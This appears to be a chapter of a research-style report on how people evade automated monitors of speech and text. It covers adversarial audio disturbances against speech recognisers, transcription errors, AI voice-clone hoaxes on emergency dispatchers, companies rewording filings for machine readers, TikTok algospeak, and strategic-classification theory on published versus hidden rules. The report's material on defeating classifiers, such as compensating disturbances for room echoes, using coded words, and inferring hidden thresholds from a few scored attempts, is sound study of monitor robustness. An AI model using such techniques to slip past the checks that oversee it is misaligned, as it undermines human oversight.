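A disturbance that works in a digital file may fail when somebody plays it aloud. The microphone picks up the direct sound, then echoes from the walls a few milliseconds later. Each sample in the recording therefore mixes parts of the disturbance that the attacker calculated for different moments, so effects on the classifier that added up in the digital file partly cancel out. Loudspeakers and microphones also alter the disturbance by strengthening some frequencies and weakening others.

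Schwarzer and colleagues represent the room by a filter r, which describes its pattern of echoes. With speech y, background noise b and disturbance δ, the model receives

r ∗ (y + b + δ)

where ∗ means that the filter acts on everything in the brackets. If the attacker knows r, the software can allow for the echoes in advance. Schwarzer and colleagues did this successfully in simulated rooms, although it made the disturbance much harder to calculate and to keep inaudible. In a real room, r changes when the speaker moves the phone, so an attacker would need a disturbance that worked for many possible filters.

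Phone compression presents a similar problem. To save data, it discards details that listeners are unlikely to miss, and a disturbance designed to be inaudible depends on such details. An attacker who knew which kind of compression the call would use could again try to allow for it. Xie and colleagues mention microphones, rooms and compression as complications, but tested only digital audio. Dar and colleagues also tested only digital audio. Both groups' success rates therefore apply to someone who can alter the audio stream directly, and may be much too high for a phone call.

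### When the transcript is wrong

A speech recogniser's mistakes can hide a cue from a monitor that scores transcripts. If the caller says "I want to cancel" and the recogniser outputs "I want to counsel", one word in four is wrong (a word error rate of 25%), and the score in the phone company's filter falls from 2 to 0. If the recogniser instead outputs "I went to cancel", the error rate is the same but the score stays at 2. Mistakes can also cause false alarms, for instance when a caller says "council" and the recogniser outputs "cancel".

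The word error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how many calls the monitor will miss. The strongest attack by Xie and colleagues made the recogniser get about a third of words wrong. If errors at that rate fell at random, the recogniser would miss a single "cancel" about 36% of the time, but if the caller said it three times, it would miss all three only about 5% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, which would change these figures. Xie and colleagues did not run a text classifier on the damaged transcripts, so the effect on recall remains a guess.

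Speech recognisers can do just as badly on ordinary speech. Without any attack, wav2vec 2.0 got 26% of words wrong on Common Voice, which has more varied accents and recording quality than the audiobooks. These errors are unintentional, so they don't count as evasion, but the monitor still misses the same evidence. They may also be more frequent for people whose accents are rare in the recogniser's training data.

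Recognition errors are a particular problem for lie detection, which often relies on small words and hesitations. In the Columbia corpus, fillers and false starts were more common in lies, and a recogniser that tidies up the transcript would remove them. Levitan avoided this problem by collecting three human transcripts of each audio segment, combining them and having students correct the ones that disagreed most. The accuracy of almost 70% was therefore measured on careful transcripts, and would probably be lower with automatic ones, especially over a poor phone line.

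### Voices that software produces

Voice conversion makes one person's speech sound like somebody else's, while speech synthesis produces a voice from text. A speaker can use either without knowing anything about the monitor. In *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers* (KBIA, 2026), a report from the US broadcaster NPR, the forensic psychologist Brandon May says he can clone his voice for less than $20 and adjust its pitch, intonation and pauses. This gives a nervous speaker control they may lack over their own voice. A stress classifier that listened to a synthetic voice would measure the software's settings, which may not reflect how the caller feels. A monitor that scores the transcript would still receive the caller's words.

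The KBIA story concerns human listeners. In August 2026, a caller with an AI-generated voice made a bomb threat against a high school in Yuba County, California. Police responded overnight and the school cancelled classes, but there was no bomb. Mel Maier, who heads an association of emergency communications staff, says dispatchers used to recognise the voices in such calls easily. Vice described an earlier series of hoaxes in which the voice sounded artificial and hardly changed between calls. Newer voices pause naturally and say "uh", so hesitation no longer shows that a person is speaking.

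Nobody knows how common these calls are. In a survey with 766 responses, about 14% of dispatchers said someone had targeted them with AI tools. The true figure could be higher, because dispatchers could report only the calls they recognised or suspected, or lower, because they may sometimes have mistaken a real voice for a synthetic one.

Dispatchers do have evidence besides the voice. April Heinze of NENA, another association for emergency call staff, says that most hoaxers avoid dialling 911 directly because it reveals their location and phone number. They call a police station or courthouse, which transfers them. Maier's association is also developing questions so specific that an AI could not find or guess the answers, much as an investigator checks a suspect's story against outside facts. Both associations keep the details of their training secret so that hoaxers cannot adapt to it.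 (Software for detecting synthetic speech and filtering out disturbances belongs with the defences in a later section.)

Better detection would not necessarily stop the hoaxes. Heinze and Maier both say that dispatchers will send help even when a call shows signs of being fake, because ignoring a real emergency could lead to deaths.

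## Do people outside the laboratory talk differently when a machine listens?

Investment funds use software to scan company reports for signs of trouble, and companies can look up some of the words that the software counts against them. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, found that companies whose reports had many machine readers used fewer of these words after researchers published a list of them. Their managers also sounded more positive on calls with investors, although this is weaker evidence that they were responding to software. On social media, many people use coded words to get past moderation, but interviews with them are better evidence of why they do it than of whether they need to.

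### Counting the machine readers

Listed companies in the United States send the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a long report every year and shorter ones during the year. Cao and colleagues collected 359,819 of these filings from 2003 to 2016 and published the final version of their study in *The Review of Financial Studies* in 2023.

The researchers could not observe who or what read a filing, so they used downloads as a proxy. The SEC's log recorded the internet address behind each download. If an address downloaded filings from more than 50 companies in one day, they treated it as a machine. For each new filing, they averaged the machine downloads of the company's filings over roughly the previous year. The wording of the new filing could not have affected this number.

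Machine downloads of filings rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, and their share of all downloads rose from 39% to 78%. Among the investors the researchers could identify, five of the ten heaviest machine downloaders were hedge funds that trade on statistical models. A program may download a filing without ever analysing it, so machine downloads are an upper limit on machine reading.

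Companies whose filings were downloaded more often by machines also formatted them in ways that help software, such as marking where each table begins and ends. Downloads by people showed no such relationship. Companies therefore seem to know that software reads their filings, but this formatting helps the software find the figures rather than helping companies evade it.

### The word list of 2011

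For years, researchers measured the tone of financial texts by counting words that a general English dictionary from Harvard listed as negative. This worked badly because almost three-quarters of the words on that list are not usually negative in finance. "Liability" is one example, since every healthy company has liabilities. In 2011, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list made for financial documents, which became the leading list for software that scores such documents. Companies that wanted a better score could then see which words to avoid.

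Cao and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences to find out whether companies did so. These invented figures show how it works.

| Words from the finance list, per 100 words | Before 2011 | After 2011 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with many machine readers | 1.70 | 1.50 | −0.20 |
| Companies with few machine readers | 1.60 | 1.55 | −0.05 |

Subtracting each group's "before" value from its "after" value removes anything permanent about that group, such as a habit of writing gloomy reports. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes anything that affected both equally, such as the recovery from the 2008 financial crisis. The result, −0.15, is the effect of the list if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

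The researchers then repeated the comparison with the older Harvard list. If the companies whose filings were heavily downloaded just had better news to report, they should have used fewer negative words from both lists. If they were writing for software that used the new list, they should have used fewer words from that list only.

The real analysis used the full range of machine downloads instead of two groups:

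negative words = β₁ × (machine downloads × after) + β₂ × machine downloads + controls

Here "after" is 1 for filings from 2012 onwards and 0 for those up to 2010. The researchers left out 2011. β₁ measures how much the relationship between machine downloads and negative words changed. The controls include the year, the company's size and profits, and downloads by people. One version compared companies in the same industry, and another compared each company with itself over time.

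The table converts β₁ into the change after 2011 for a company with almost six times as many machine downloads, which is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale.

| Negative words per 10,000 | Average filing | Change, same industry | Change, same company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance list of 2011 | 163 | −11 | −9 |
| Older Harvard list | 404 | +2 (not significant) | +5 |

The effect is small, about 5–7% of the finance-list words in an average filing, but better news does not easily explain the contrast between the lists. Cao and colleagues suspect that some managers replaced finance-list words with synonyms on the Harvard list, and the rise in Harvard words fits this.

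The timing also supports their explanation. They compared the third of filings expected to have the most machine downloads with the third expected to have the fewest. Until 2011, the use of finance-list words relative to Harvard words followed a similar path in both groups. After that, it fell further in the group with more expected downloads. Loughran and McDonald had put a draft online in 2009, so the 2011 date is imprecise. Any company that used the draft would have changed its wording before the official publication, which would probably make the measured effect too small.

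### Better writing, better news or evasion?

Several of the words that declined most describe specific events, such as "restatement", "misstatement" and "restructuring". The ten words with the largest percentage falls became 10–35% less common. That comparison covers all companies before and after 2011, so it doesn't isolate the response to machines. Companies may have had fewer accounts to correct. In a June 2022 draft, Cao and colleagues adjusted for actual restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives, and the main result held.

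The same draft reports that companies about to raise a lot of money, which had more to gain from a good score, cut finance-list words more than others. Companies in industries with a high risk of lawsuits, where misleading investors is more expensive, cut them less. Companies that weigh the benefits of a better score against its costs would produce this pattern, while a general fashion for cheerful business writing would not obviously do so. Cao and colleagues connect their findings to strategic classification, which models this choice.

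Cao and colleagues also tested the effect of Google's release of the language model BERT in 2018. Companies whose shareholders were more likely to use AI reduced the share of sentences that BERT rated as negative. This result is less convincing. The download log had ended in 2017, so the researchers had to estimate machine readership from investors' job adverts and the supply of IT graduates near their headquarters. They also compared 2016 and 2017 with only one later year, 2019. BERT provides no list of words to avoid, so a manager would have to run drafts through a model to see which sentences it rated as negative. The researchers do mention anecdotal reports of companies testing drafts on software.

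Neither test shows that the companies got the same message past the software. The researchers counted words and sentences but did not check whether the companies still reported the bad news. A company that writes "we revised last year's accounts" still tells human readers about the restatement, while one that leaves it out withholds the information from everyone.

Investors could also have lost useful information even if companies still disclosed every fact. The finance list became worse at predicting share returns after 2011, as we would expect if companies had learned to game it. But trading signals often stop working once researchers publish them, because other investors start trading on them.

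### Executives' voices

Managers present their company's results on earnings calls, where analysts can ask questions. Cao and colleagues analysed 43,462 recordings of calls that 3,290 companies held between 2010 and 2016. They used free software called pyAudioAnalysis to rate how positive and how excited each call sounded, on scales from −1 to 1.

Managers of companies with more machine downloads sounded more positive. Those at a company with almost six times as many downloads scored about 0.07 higher on positivity, or 0.28 standard deviations. The difference in excitement was less than 0.1 standard deviations and not significant in every version of the analysis. Allowing for how far earnings had beaten analysts' forecasts barely changed either result. Managers of companies with more downloads by people sounded slightly less positive, so general popularity with investors doesn't seem to explain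 the link.

This is weaker causal evidence than the word-list result because there was no event that allowed a before-and-after comparison. The researchers also had no vocal equivalent of the Harvard list, which would be a cue that people notice but software ignores. They had no data on who or what listened to the calls, so they had to assume that companies with many machine readers also had many machine listeners. A manager who had good reason to expect a strong year, or who had taken public speaking lessons to impress human investors, would sound more positive whether or not software was listening. Cao and colleagues cite a study in which venture capitalists were more likely to back founders who sounded positive and excited.

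Some executives train to speak with software in mind. Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, told the *Financial Times* in 2020 that he had been coached to avoid certain words and phrases that algorithms might pick up. But his firm uses such algorithms to trade, so he was more likely than most executives to know about them. His coaching also concerned his words, not his tone of voice.

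An executive who sounds cheerful on every call may gain little from it. IR Impact's *Mind your tone* (2022) describes a commercial tool that builds a model of each speaker over time. If the tool compares a call with the speaker's earlier ones, as Levitan's software did with answers, it will treat constant cheerfulness as normal for that speaker.

Later studies suggest that executives have only partial control over how they sound. Sul, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Fear Cautions, Anger Commands*, used software to measure fear in the voices of managers at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. Fear predicted later poor performance, especially when managers announced good earnings. If all of them had learned to hide their fear, it would no longer have predicted performance.

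UNC Kenan-Flagler, a US business school, describes another project that covered more than 16,000 hours of calls from 1,700 companies. The researchers compared how often each manager said "um" or "ah" when answering questions and when giving prepared remarks. A manager who rehearsed only the prepared remarks could make the difference more obvious.

Executives may also make themselves harder to understand. Chicago Booth's *On Earnings Calls, Do Executives Mumble on Purpose?* reports on nearly 29,000 calls between 2008 and 2020. Bok Baik and three colleagues measured unclear speech by how uncertain speech recognition software was about each letter. Investors traded less when managers spoke unclearly, which managers tended to do when results were bad. The link between clear speech and lasting earnings was strongest among executives whose newly vested shares gave them the most to gain from the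 share price.

The researchers suspect that some of this is deliberate. An executive with bad news might also stumble out of embarrassment, although that would not explain why the link was stronger for executives who held more shares. The study measured how investors reacted and did not test whether executives were trying to defeat software. Mumbling would make an automatic transcript less accurate, but it would also hide the message from the people on the call.

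Since the release of ChatGPT, the wording of earnings calls has been harder to interpret, because a language model may have written part of the script. *More Than Human*, a study of calls from 2015 to 2024, found that AI-generated language was more positive than the rest, and that managers with stronger reasons to mislead investors used less of it. An upbeat script may reflect the drafting tool's style rather than an attempt to please an algorithm. AI drafting cannot explain the change after 2011, though, which came long before such tools were common.

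### Coded words on social media

Algospeak is coded vocabulary that people use online to avoid automated moderation, whether or not the moderation they fear exists. A well-known example is "le$bean" for "lesbian", which some people pronounce "le dollar bean". Forbes reported a 2022 poll in which nearly a third of American social media users said they had used emojis or alternative phrases to get around moderation. The figure is self-reported and doesn't show how often they did it.

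Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023), in *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, interviewed 19 TikTok creators. The creators tried to predict how the algorithm would interpret a video, then chose words they hoped would satisfy it while still letting their intended audience find the video. They complained that moderation ignored context, made seemingly random mistakes and treated marginalised groups unfairly. Most suspected that TikTok also analysed the audio, so they used coded words in speech as well as in captions.

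Many people who used algospeak were discussing legitimate subjects. In a companion paper to *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, creators described using it for harmless topics that TikTok seemed not to want. Others use it when supporting people who self-harm, because they fear that a filter will classify their support as encouragement. In *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, the anthropologist Kendra Calhoun tells Yates that TikTok's moderation particularly affects people whom society already marginalises.

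People whom moderators have better reasons to stop also use this technique. Some anti-vaccination groups on Facebook, for instance, renamed themselves as dance or dinner parties. A monitor that treated coded language itself as a sign of wrongdoing would flag both these groups and the people offering support.

It is unclear how much of this caution is necessary. A TikTok spokeswoman told *The New York Times* that users' fears were misplaced, and pointed to popular videos on subjects related to sex. Creators cannot easily check, because a video may reach few people for many reasons besides moderation. If a coded video does well, its creator may credit the code even though the plain version would have done just as well. Interviews cannot settle this, so researchers would have to randomly assign matched videos to be posted with or without the code.

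Algospeak can cause problems for its users. The creators in the companion study found that it often made good content harder to produce. Outsiders can also misread it. The actress Julia Fox replied unsympathetically to a TikTok post about "mascara", not knowing that the writer was using the word to refer to sexual abuse, and later apologised. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) found that as the amount of algospeak in a message increased, language models detected less of it but also interpreted less of it correctly. Insiders might understand more than the models did, but the study did not test people.

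Codes also stop working over time. In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, Daniel Klug says that TikTok soon detects a new misspelling, and people move on to other codes, images or gestures. Each change makes the code harder for newcomers to follow, so a group that wants to reach the public cannot change its vocabulary indefinitely.

### Why a missing word proves little

If a word that a monitor searches for becomes rarer, evasion is only one possible reason, and most of the others would lower the monitor's score in the same way.

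| Reason | What happens to the message | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The intended audience still understands it | The change follows news about the monitor and affects only the cues it uses |
| Clearer writing | Readers understand it more easily | Readers do better on questions about the new version |
| Self-censorship | Some or all of it disappears | People stop discussing the subject in any words |
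| Group slang | Members understand it and outsiders may not | Members use the same words where nobody monitors them |
| A change in events | There is less to report | Independent records show fewer such events |

The word-list study comes closest to separating evasion from other changes in how people talk, because it had a date, a comparison list and some records of actual events. However, it did not check whether readers still received the message, so it cannot distinguish evasion from self-censorship.

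Companies do sometimes stay silent. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* treats the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 as an event, much as Cao and colleagues treated the word list. Companies whose disclosures were more exposed to AI processing made fewer voluntary disclosures after the launch. In the study's theoretical model, an AI sometimes generates false information about a company, which makes it easier for companies to say nothing.

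Companies can also leave out information by accident when software smooths their prose. Esade's *When AI writes risk* warns investors not to mistake smoother language for better disclosure, since a shorter document may contain less information.

On social media, evasion is hardest to distinguish from slang. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) notes that people may disguise words so that only certain users understand them. A group might keep such a code even if the platform switched off its filters. People also avoided sensitive words long before automated moderation. The linguist Erica Brozovsky explains on PBS that every language has taboo subjects and euphemisms for them. Writers in tsarist Russia hid political criticism in fables to get it past human censors.

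A person can have several of these motives at once, and the motives can change. Somebody may first use a coded word to avoid a filter, then keep using it because their friends do. Calhoun calls the practice "linguistic self-censorship", although creators who use coded words are still discussing the subject. Studies of algospeak will tend to miss the people whom moderation has silenced, because creators who drop a subject altogether leave no posts about it for researchers to collect.

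### Recorded calls in prisons, workplaces and banks

None of these studies covers private calls recorded by a prison, an employer or a bank, and the findings may not apply to them. Companies and TikTok creators address a wide audience, so they need words that strangers can understand. Two people on the phone can agree on a private code beforehand. That code may never appear in anyone else's speech, which gives the classifier's operator few examples to learn from.

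The closest evidence comes from the Oklahoma jail, where the prospect of voice analysis may have made arrestees more honest about their drug use. But they were answering a researcher's questions before a urine test, which is very different from talking to a friend or colleague on a recorded line.

An operator could announce a monitor on some randomly chosen lines before others and compare the calls to see whether people talk differently. A fall in flagged words would not be enough to show evasion, because callers might have stopped the behaviour, avoided the subject or moved to a phone that nobody records. To tell these explanations apart, the operator would need to know what the callers did afterwards, and would need someone who knows them to judge what they meant.

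## When does knowing the rule defeat it?

The companies that avoided words on the 2011 finance list had learned what the software counted and adjusted to it. Strategic classification is the theory of how to choose a rule when people will adapt to it. It predicts that a published rule fails if its designer ignores this response, but that a stricter rule can work as well as the original did while it was secret, or better if the stricter rule is harder for liars to meet than for truth tellers. Either way, some honest people have to make an extra effort to be believed.

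Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between a Jury, who publishes a classifier, and a Contestant, who studies it and may change their features before the Jury applies it. A Contestant who starts with features x chooses the x′ that will

maximise benefit(x′) − c(x, x′).

The benefit is a fixed amount if the changed version x′ passes and zero if it fails, and c is the cost of the change. People change only if some passing version has a cost below that benefit, and they pick the one with the lowest cost. The Jury knows the cost function and wants to classify people by what they were before any change. Both sides can gain here, since an honest claimant and an insurer both want a genuine claim to pass, whereas earlier work on spam often treated one side's gain as the other's loss.

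### An insurer that counts details

Suppose an insurer's monitor counts the details in a claim and passes anyone who gives at least 5. Passing is worth 1 to the claimant, and each added detail reduces that benefit by 0.25. A claimant who knows the rule will therefore add as many as 4 details to pass, assuming that people who would just break even go ahead. A liar who would naturally have given 1 detail now passes.

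The insurer can raise the bar to 9 details. Only people with at least 5 natural details can add enough to reach it, so the same people pass as when the bar was 5 and nobody knew about it. But truthful claimants with 5 to 8 details now have to add more to pass.

Now suppose that inventing a detail takes a liar 0.5 units of effort, while remembering one still takes a truthful claimant 0.25. Liars can then add only 2 details. With a bar of 7, truthful claimants who start with 3 details pass, but liars pass only if they start with 5.

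| Rule | Cost of a detail | Truthful claimants pass from | Liars pass from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar of 5, unknown | nobody adds any | 5 | 5 |
| Bar of 5, published | 0.25 for everyone | 1 | 1 |
| Bar of 9, published | 0.25 for everyone | 5 | 5 |
| Bar of 7, published | 0.25 for truthful claimants, 0.5 for liars | 3 | 5 |

With the bar at 7, the cue separates the groups better than it did when nobody knew about it. If the insurer leaves the bar at 5, the cue loses its value, as Goodhart's law predicts, but the insurer can avoid this by allowing for how people respond to the rule.

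Economists have known since Michael Spence's 1973 work on signalling that an action can reveal what someone is like if it is harder for some types of people than others. The signal can also mislead, if the action is easier for the people it is meant to screen out. If a fluent liar needs 0.1 units of effort to invent each detail, they can add 10 to their single natural detail and pass the threshold of 9. With the same total effort, a truthful but hesitant claimant who needs 0.5 units per detail can add only 2, and fails with a total of 5 or 6. When the ability to game a rule varies for reasons unrelated to honesty, raising the threshold cannot restore the original division between liars and truthful claimants.

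Adding details is probably harder for liars, because they have to invent them and, under the Verifiability Approach, risk having them checked. But a language model makes inventing them much easier. If it cut a liar's effort to 0.05 per detail, the liar could add 20 details, and the bar of 7 would not stop anyone.

### When can a designer find the best rule?

The insurer has only one cue and can try each possible bar. With many cues, the difficulty depends on the form of the costs. Hardt and colleagues call a cost separable if

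c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}.

In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function, which assigns a cost to every version of a person's features. Changing to a more expensive version costs the difference, and changing to a cheaper one is free. The paper's example is a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success at school. A family with 50 books can reach 100 by buying another 50, even if nobody reads them.

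With separable costs, only the easiest passing version matters, because anyone who can produce another passing version can produce that one too. The designer therefore loses nothing by passing every statement at or above some threshold of difficulty, and only has to find the threshold that makes the fewest errors on labelled examples. Hardt and colleagues prove that this gets arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy with a manageable amount of data and computing. That accuracy may still be poor, since no threshold will separate lies from true accounts if the difficulty of producing a statement is unrelated to its truth.

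For general costs, they prove that finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently as the problem grows. This holds even for metric costs, which behave like distances in that changing A into B costs the same as changing B into A, and going through an intermediate step never costs less than making the change directly.

Speech may fall in between. A liar might invent details, borrow them from a real trip or ask a language model for them, and will choose the easiest option. If each option has a separable cost function, an extended version of the method still works, but its computing time grows exponentially with the number of options. These results concern how hard it is to design a good rule, and a rule that is hard to design may still be hard to evade.

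Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They based the cost of changing a message on the revenue a spammer would lose, for example by removing a link to malware. Their method beat a standard classifier once there was even a small amount of gaming, including when their assumptions about costs were partly wrong.

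### Paying people to game a rule

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tested this kind of rule on people. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya and installed an app that recorded how the owners used their phones, but not what they said. The app imitated lenders that set credit limits based on phone use.

To measure how hard each behaviour was to change, the researchers paid people to change one at a time, offering, for example, 3 shillings for each text sent in a week. Texts were easier to increase than calls, and outgoing communications were easier to increase than incoming ones. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

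The researchers then built rules that allowed for these costs. If β is the set of weights in the rule and C the matrix of costs, the model predicts that a person will shift their behaviour from x to x + C⁻¹β. An ordinary method chooses the weights that best fit x, while the robust method chooses those that best fit the shifted behaviour:

minimise Σ [y − β₀ − β(x + C⁻¹β)]²

Here y is the trait the rule tries to predict and β₀ is a constant. Behaviours that are easy to fake get less weight.

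In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they had a certain trait, such as a high income. Showing people the rule reduced predictive performance by an average of 23% for ordinary rules and about 8% for robust ones. However, the rules predicted some traits poorly even before anyone tried to game them. Simple three-behaviour rules explained less than 2% of the variation in income and in intelligence scores, compared with 62% for overall phone activity.

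A robust rule's accuracy also depends on people responding as predicted. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues chose to show how ordinary methods can fail, the ordinary rule's squared error rose from 0.27 to 3,961 once people gamed it. The robust rule's error was 1.9 with gaming but 9.2 without it, so it did much worse than the ordinary rule when there was no gaming.

### Would it be safer to hide the rule?

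The insurer's secret bar of 5 divided people just as well as the published bar of 9, and no honest claimant had to do anything extra. This is the case for secrecy, which many companies combine with regular retraining. Hardt and colleagues reply that details leak and that outsiders can learn a rule from its decisions. In the experiment by Pfründer and colleagues, a language model needed only a score and a few attempts. Björkegren and colleagues cite research on fish vendors in Chile, where stricter enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish helped vendors learn how to get around it.

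People who learn a hidden rule imperfectly can cause more errors than people who know it exactly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows how a small mistake about the rule can lead to many errors. Suppose the insurer passes claims with at least 9 details, but claimants think 8 is enough. The two thresholds give different results only for claims with exactly 8 details. But claimants who start with 5, 6 or 7 details add just enough to reach 8, so they fail along with those who already had 8. If they had known the real threshold, they would all have passed.

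Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the error rate when a rule is hidden minus the error rate when the same rule is public. Their analysis implies that

price of opacity ≥ share of decisions that flip − 2 × error rate of the published rule.

For example, suppose the published rule is wrong about 5% of people and hiding it flips the decision for 30%. At most 5 percentage points of the flips can correct errors, so at least 25 points must create new ones. The error rate therefore rises by at least 20 points.

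This comparison favours publication because the designer built the hidden rule for people who would know it. The insurer would do better with a hidden bar of 5 as long as nobody learned anything about it. The price of opacity was also negative in some of the researchers' experiments. In their experiments with loan data, secrecy could particularly harm people with few social connections, who see fewer decisions from which to learn the rule.

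Secrecy also has a drawback when a designer keeps changing the rule. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people who cannot see the current classifier and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. Hiding the classifier multiplies the designer's worst-case number of mistakes, though typical cases could be much less severe.

### Telling people part of the rule

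A designer can also publish part of the rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues give an example where scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and only people with at least 1.9 are qualified. People gain 1 from passing and lose 1 for each point they add to their score. If the designer publishes a bar of 2, the highest possible score, everyone who starts at 1 or above can reach it, and only 55% of decisions are correct.

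The designer could reveal only that the bar is either 1.8 or 2. If people believe that 1.8 is nine times as likely, unqualified people raise their scores to 1.8 at most, because another 10% chance of passing is not worth the extra effort. Qualified people are already within 0.1 of 2, so they find it worthwhile to reach 2, and every decision is then correct.

The announcement is true, but it works only because people misjudge which bar is more likely. About 45% of them pay to reach 1.8 and then fail. If an insurer kept doing this, claimants would probably stop believing in the lower bar.

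In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) assume that people are more cautious. The designer publishes several possible rules and privately chooses one, and people change only if they can satisfy all of them. For example, a company might announce that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. A candidate who is good at only one must study the other or risk failing, while a candidate who is good at both doesn't have to do anything.

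On simulated data designed to illustrate the method, a standard robust rule reached 88.4% accuracy. Publishing two possible rules raised accuracy to 94.5%, and publishing three raised it to 99.2%. In another simulation, the burden on qualified people fell and then rose as the designer added possible rules, so more uncertainty was not always better.

Hikri and Rosenfeld also show that leaving only the threshold vague cannot raise accuracy above the best level possible without gaming, but uncertainty about which cues count can. For example, an interviewer might say they will judge either the amount of detail or the consistency between two tellings, so that a cautious liar has to prepare for both. A liar willing to gamble could prepare for only one.

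### Changing the cue or changing the fact

A school that counts books has a problem because buying books doesn't make a child a better student. If it tested reading instead, a child who practised for the test would also become a better reader. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, call features causal if changing them changes the outcome, and spurious if they are only correlated with it. For example, income may help someone repay a loan, while education may predict repayment only because both depend on family background.

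A rule that uses only causal features can provably make no errors if hidden factors leave the outcome uncertain only within a limited range of those features, and everyone in that range is able to move out of it. The designer can then set a standard high enough that everyone who meets it is qualified. Without those conditions, the prediction loss of the best causal rule still has an upper limit after people respond, whereas a rule that also uses spurious features can do arbitrarily badly. But the causal rule gives up useful information, so it may do worse if few people respond.

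This is little help to a monitor that looks for lies in a transcript. A false statement does not become true when the speaker adds details or stops saying "um". The words are evidence of the lie and do not cause it, so the monitor has no causal cue to use.

Knowing the rule is less likely to defeat a classifier that monitors conduct. If a platform wants fewer insults, a user who stops insulting people to get past the filter has done what the platform wanted. Switching to a coded insult is evasion, because it changes the cue the filter detects but keeps the meaning.

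Góis and colleagues add that stricter rules can benefit the people being classified, if passing wrongly would harm them later. For example, a borrower who gets a loan they cannot repay may lose their home. Liars seldom suffer from being believed, so this argument rarely applies to lie detection.

### What honest speakers pay

When changing the features cannot change the outcome, a designer who gains by raising the bar makes qualified people pay more to pass. Milli, Dragan and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, prove this and measure the effect as social burden. For the insurer, it is

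burden = average, over truthful claimants, of the lowest cost of reaching a passing claim.

Suppose equal numbers of truthful claimants start with 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 details. Passing is worth 1 to each of them, and each detail they add reduces their payoff by 0.25. Their average burden is zero with a bar of 5, 0.15 with a bar of 7 and 0.5 with a bar of 9.

Milli and colleagues show that this burden can disproportionately harm disadvantaged groups. A truthful claimant speaking a second language might find each detail twice as hard to add. With a bar of 9, that person would need 7 natural details to pass instead of 5. The monitor might also treat them much like a liar, since it relies on details being hard for liars to add.

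The formula leaves out another drawback of detail counting. An honest witness who remembers only five details may add guesses to raise the count, so a rule meant to catch false statements could lead to more of them in honest accounts.

Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) argue in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that the standard theory leads designers to impose too much of this burden. The theory assumes that everyone who could profit from gaming a rule will do so perfectly, which justifies a very high bar. They prove that the resulting rule imposes the greatest burden of all the rules that would be optimal under a broad range of assumptions about behaviour. If people respond with random errors, the best bar is lower.

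### Do speakers respond as the theory predicts?

If claimants behaved exactly as the standard theory assumes, nobody would submit a claim with 5 to 8 details, because everyone who started there would add enough to reach the insurer's bar of 9. Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for such gaps in existing data and found none. American credit scores from 2003 showed no break at 620, a common cut-off for cheaper loans, and Yelp restaurant ratings showed no significant break where the site rounds up to the next half star. They concede that lenders use different cut-offs and other information, which could also hide a gap.

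The Kenyan participants were imprecise too. Those who saw the rule's weights tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by very different amounts, while those who did not often changed it in the wrong direction.

People can misread a rule even when they can see it. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) reports a user study in which participants tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. The bias grew when the rule had more features or more uneven weights, and many speech monitors have both.

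Ebrahimi and colleagues show that a company can do worse when people misread its rule than when they game it perfectly. This happens if enough qualified people fall short of the bar or don't try, while enough unqualified people overshoot and pass.

Speakers also cannot adjust each cue separately. A longer answer contains more details, but it also gives the speaker more chances to hesitate or contradict themselves. The cost matrix in the Kenyan study could represent such links, but the researchers could not estimate them reliably from their sample and set them to zero. Estimating them for a monitor that uses hundreds of words as cues would require far more data, and the monitor's operator cannot easily pay people to lie in genuine claims.

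People respond to the rule they think is in force. TikTok creators, for example, disguise words that the platform may not be filtering. An operator can therefore burden honest speakers without using a monitor.

False beliefs matter most when liars know about the rule and honest people don't. The insurer's threshold of 9 details restored the original division only because truthful claimants knew to add details. If only liars have read the rule, and each added detail lowers their payoff by 0.25, liars who would naturally give 5 details can add enough to pass, while truthful claimants must naturally give 9. Publishing the rule does not solve this by itself, because a fraudster has more reason to read it than somebody making one genuine claim.

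## What makes a monitor harder to evade?

Besides choosing a better rule, an operator can make the classifier harder to fool or add checks around it. In experiments, several defences cut the success rate of evasion by more than half. But in nearly all of those experiments, software produced the evasions, often without taking the defence into account. Researchers have tested few defences against people who knew about them and could adjust.

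### Cleaning up the text

Normalisation turns unusual text into a standard form before the classifier scores it. The software may delete invisible characters, replace lookalike characters with ordinary letters or correct spelling. If it changes "cnacel" back to "cancel", the phone company's filter gives the word its usual +2.

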